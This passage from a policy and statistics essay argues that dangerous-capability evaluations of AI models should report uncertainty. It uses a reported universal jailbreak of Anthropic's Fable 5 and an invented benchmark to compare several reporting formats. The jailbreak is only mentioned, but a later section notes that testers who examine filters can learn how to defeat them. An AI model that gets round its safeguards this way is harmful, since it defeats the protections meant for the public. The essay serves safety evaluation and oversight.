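Most of the public information about the evidence therefore came from the company. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported two possible sources for the government's concern. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had announced "substantial progress" towards a jailbreak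 that would work on almost any request, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a finding from Amazon had alarmed Commerce. Neither report establishes why the government acted.

Anthropic's own evidence also lacked error bars. The company said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though it expected someone to find one eventually. If the total was 3,000 hours and discoveries come at a constant average rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about one per 1,000 hours. At that limit, equally skilled attackers who spent 10,000 hours between them would find about ten on average.

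Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the second letter gave two grounds. Anthropic had agreed to detect and report security risks, work with the government on releases and disclose malicious use. Commerce had also updated its evaluation of diversion risk, the danger that the models would reach users who should not have them. Neither ground is a new measurement of what the models can do.

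No official statement from those weeks appears to have included a capability score, a probability of harm or a range for either. The law professor Rozenshtein called the first letter "standardless" and said its technical facts were contested. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that the action may have been legitimate but objects to the secrecy. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) pointed out that the framework required by the executive order was still not public, and that it was unclear which models it covered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what probability of harm would lead officials to block a release.

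Officials could have been right to act on weak evidence. Suppose the withdrawal cost $500 million in lost sales and lost use, and the feared attack would have cost $100 billion. If the withdrawal would have prevented the whole loss, it was worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. If attackers could have got almost the same help from other models, so that it would have prevented only 5% of the loss, the cut-off was

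$500 million / (0.05 × $100 billion) = 10%.

The dispute between Anthropic and the government was largely about that second quantity, how much difference the models made. Comparing the models with rivals on the same tasks would have addressed it directly. Anthropic described such a comparison in words, and the government published none.

### An invented result

A made-up evaluation can show what the proposed formats would give the person deciding on deployment. A company asks its model 120 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, five on each of 24 scenarios. The model answers 78 correctly, or 65%. It gets all five questions right in 12 scenarios, three of the five in another six, and none in the remaining six.

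As before, danger begins at 75%, with harm certain above that line and impossible below it. The decider can turn on a filter that costs $50 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss, so the cost-loss ratio is 5%. The calculations treat each interval as a rough probability distribution.

The 65% score looks reassuring on its own because it is 10 points below the danger line. The model also passes with the 8-point margin, which lowers the cutoff to 67%.

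### Clustered standard errors

In 2024 Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that developers should report a standard error with every score. The simple formula gives

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 120) ≈ 4.4 points,

and a 95% interval of about 56% to 74%. The interval excludes the danger line, and the chance that the model is over it is only about 1%. On that evidence, the decider should leave the filter off.

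But the simple formula treats the 120 questions as independent, when answers from the same scenario tend to be right or wrong together. Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this:

SE = √[SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)].

SE₀ is the simple standard error, n is the number of questions, sᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same scenario. A pair adds to it when the model gets both right or both wrong, and subtracts from it when the answers differ. Here the sum is 73.2, so

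SE = √(0.0019 + 73.2/14,400) ≈ 8.4 points.

The interval widens to between 49% and 81%, and the chance of being over the line rises to about 12%. The decider should now turn the filter on, even though the data are the same. Miller found that clustering could more than triple the standard error on some popular benchmarks, so an increase of this size is plausible.

Miller also recommended comparing two models question by question. This is relevant to an exemption in the Code that lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already passed. One condition is that the model's benchmark scores are no higher than the other model's, within a negligible margin of error. If two models each score 65% on 120 independent questions, the 95% margin on the difference between them is plus or minus 12 percentage points, which is too large to call negligible. Shrinking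 it to 2 points would take about 4,400 questions, or about 2,200 if both models answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5.

A clustered standard error shows how much the score depends on which scenarios happened to be in the test. It doesn't account for weak elicitation, leaked answers, or doubt about whether 75% is the right threshold.

### Small samples and hierarchical models

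Standard errors of this kind rely on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued in 2025 that evaluators should not rely on it with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if a model fails all 20 tasks, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 20 failures don't prove that the model could never succeed.

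A Bayesian calculation avoids this absurdity. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the 95% credible interval after 20 failures runs from 0.1% to 16%. Suppose a success rate of 10% would be dangerous. The chance that the true rate is above 10% is still 0.9²¹, or 11%, so a decider with a ratio of 5% should take the precaution even though the model failed every task.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute extended this approach in *HiBayES*, a 2025 framework for analysing evaluations with hierarchical Bayesian models. As in the pooled analysis of the wet-lab trial, results from one scenario inform the estimates for the others. The analyst uses the data to estimate how much the scenarios differ in difficulty. In the invented test, a simple version of the method would put the model's success rate in the six failed scenarios at about 6% instead of zero. The method can also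 separate several sources of variation, such as differences between scenarios, repeated attempts and models.

A Bayesian analysis requires prior assumptions, which can determine the decision when data are scarce. Suppose the company expected a score of about 55%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, because older models scored around that level. Combining this with the clustered result gives an estimate of 61% and a 1.4% chance that the true score is above the threshold, so the filter stays off. If the company instead expected 70%, because scores had been rising with every model, the estimate is 67% and the chance is 11%, so the filter goes on.

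The second prior is easier to defend when the model is the company's most capable yet, because an average of past models will lag behind a rising trend. But the people deciding on deployment can debate the choice of prior only if the report states which one was used.

### STREAM

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers much of the information that statistics leave out. Its first version applies to chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow it should explain which threat a test is meant to measure, how they built and graded the questions, which version of the model they tested and how they elicited its abilities. They should report performance with a measure of uncertainty and a human baseline, and explain how the results led to their conclusion and what result would have overturned it.

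For the invented test, a report of this kind might show that the model had no search tools and only one attempt at each question, and that better tools had raised the previous model's score by 6 points. A careful decider could then move the estimate from 65% to 71%. If that correction has a standard deviation of 4 points, the total standard deviation is √(8.4² + 4²) ≈ 9.3 points, and the chance of being over the line is 33%, which makes the filter clearly worth having.

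However, STREAM doesn't require anyone to turn the weaknesses it makes visible in a test into a probability, so the decider has to do this. A decider without technical staff could read a complete and honest report and still not know whether that probability was above 5%. The standard also deals with the evidence for a capability, and largely leaves to other kinds of analysis how that capability could lead to an attack.

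### Support for and against a risk

Some analysts doubt that a single probability is the right thing to ask for. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a proposal from CSET, a security and technology think tank at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Lohn calls the share of sides known to have a star, one in six or 17%, the Belief. The Plausibility is the share that could still have a star, which is four in six, or 67%, because two sides are known to be blank. Someone who had to name a single probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

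An evaluator can report the same information as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the harm will occur, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn's example is a group of experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 25%. That figure could come from 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The experts claim to know a great deal in the first case, but in the second they have almost no evidence, and the little they have is split one to three between extinction and survival.

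In the invented test, the evaluator might judge that the evidence gives 2% support to the model being over the line and 58% to its being under. The other 40% is ignorance, mostly because nobody has tried better tools. Belief that the model is over the line is therefore 2%, and Plausibility, which adds the ignorance, is 42%. Deciders with ratios of 1% or 50% can act on this, because neither ratio falls between those two figures. For the decider with a ratio of 5%, the choice depends on how the ignorance is treated. Setting it aside gives 2/60, or 3.3%, which is below the ratio and means no filter, while splitting it evenly gives 22%, which is above the ratio and means a filter.

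Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always limits on a probability, particularly when sources conflict. Suppose an outside tester who is 80% reliable reports that the model is over the line, and the developer, who is 75% reliable, reports that it is not. They can't both be right, so Dempster's rule, the usual method of combining such evidence, discards the 60% of the weight on both being reliable and rescales the rest to total 100%. The result is 50% support for danger, 37.5% against and 12.5% ignorance. Someone who saw only those three numbers couldn't tell that two fairly reliable sources had contradicted each other.

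The format is most useful for deciding whether to test further. A large share of ignorance suggests that another kind of test could change the estimate, but it doesn't show whether that test is affordable.

### What each report would lead to

| Report on the invented test | Chance of being over the line | Filter at a ratio of 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 65%, below the 75% line | Not given | Looks unnecessary |
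| Pass under an 8-point safety margin | Not given | Looks unnecessary |
| Simple 95% interval, 56% to 74% | 1% | No |
| Clustered 95% interval, 49% to 81% | 12% | Yes |
| Hierarchical model, prior from older models | 1.4% | No |
| Hierarchical model, prior from the trend | 11% | Yes |
| STREAM details, after the decider's own correction | 33% | Yes |
| Belief and Plausibility | 2% to 42% | Undetermined |

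The 33% figure deserves the most weight because it is the only one that accounts for both the clustering of the questions and the evidence about better tools. But it depends on a single earlier model, so the true correction could easily be smaller. Even with no correction, the clustered result supports the filter. The reports with the opposite result either don't account for the scenarios or depend on the assumption that the new model resembles the old ones.

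An 8-point margin was too small for this decider. With a standard error of 8.4 points and a ratio of 5%, the margin should have been almost 14 points, which puts the threshold at about 61%.

### False precision

Critics of numerical reporting can point out that "12%" looks like a measurement but rests on a bell curve, an invented danger line and 24 scenarios. That criticism is fair for most probabilities in AI risk. Lohn also complains that a stated probability can hide how little evidence there is.

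A company that calls a risk "acceptable" has implicitly placed it below some cut-off, so a verdict in words has the same problem. The experiments on forecasts also found that readers attach widely different numbers to the same word. The decider seldom needs much precision. With a ratio of 5%, a 9% chance and a 15% chance lead to the same decision, so the evaluator can report "roughly one in ten" and list the assumptions. The objection does hold when those assumptions move the result across the cut-off, as the two priors did. The evaluator should then give both answers and explain why they differ.

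### Cost

Better reporting takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outside evaluations can strain a company's capacity. They suggest adopting common standards, so that each evaluation needs less negotiation, and appointing one person to coordinate with the testers. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies shorten their reports.

Some of the improvements take very little work. A clustered standard error needs only a record of which questions belong together, and STREAM comes with a three-page template. Narrowing the interval takes more work. Because most of the variation is between scenarios, extra questions on the same 24 scenarios would barely reduce the standard error, and halving it would take 72 new scenarios.

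If experts charged $10,000 per scenario, the new scenarios would cost $720,000. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, and with no correction for better tools, the larger test would have about a two-thirds chance of showing that the filter is unnecessary. After accounting for the times that conclusion would be wrong, the average saving is nearly $30 million. But the new scenarios would not address weak elicitation, so the company should try better tools first.

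### Hazardous detail

A thorough report on a biological evaluation could show attackers which steps a model helps with most, and a report on safeguards could show them where to look for weaknesses. Giving outside testers access creates similar dangers. Charnock and colleagues note that testers who can adjust a model or examine its filters may learn how to defeat them, and that this knowledge could leak.

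A developer can publish most of the statistics in this section, such as the number of scenarios, the clustered interval, the prior and the effect of better tools, without revealing any test questions. For the rest, Charnock and colleagues recommend controlled interfaces that don't give testers the model itself, along with non-disclosure agreements and secure reading rooms like those used in other industries. Under the Code, developers similarly send the sample answers to the AI Office under the Act's confidentiality rules.

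In rare cases the probability itself may be sensitive, since announcing a 33% chance that a model can help make a weapon might attract people who want to make one. A company could give that figure to regulators first and publish it once the filter is running. Regulators would still have the figure when they needed it, and the public would see it soon enough to judge whether the regulators had used it well.
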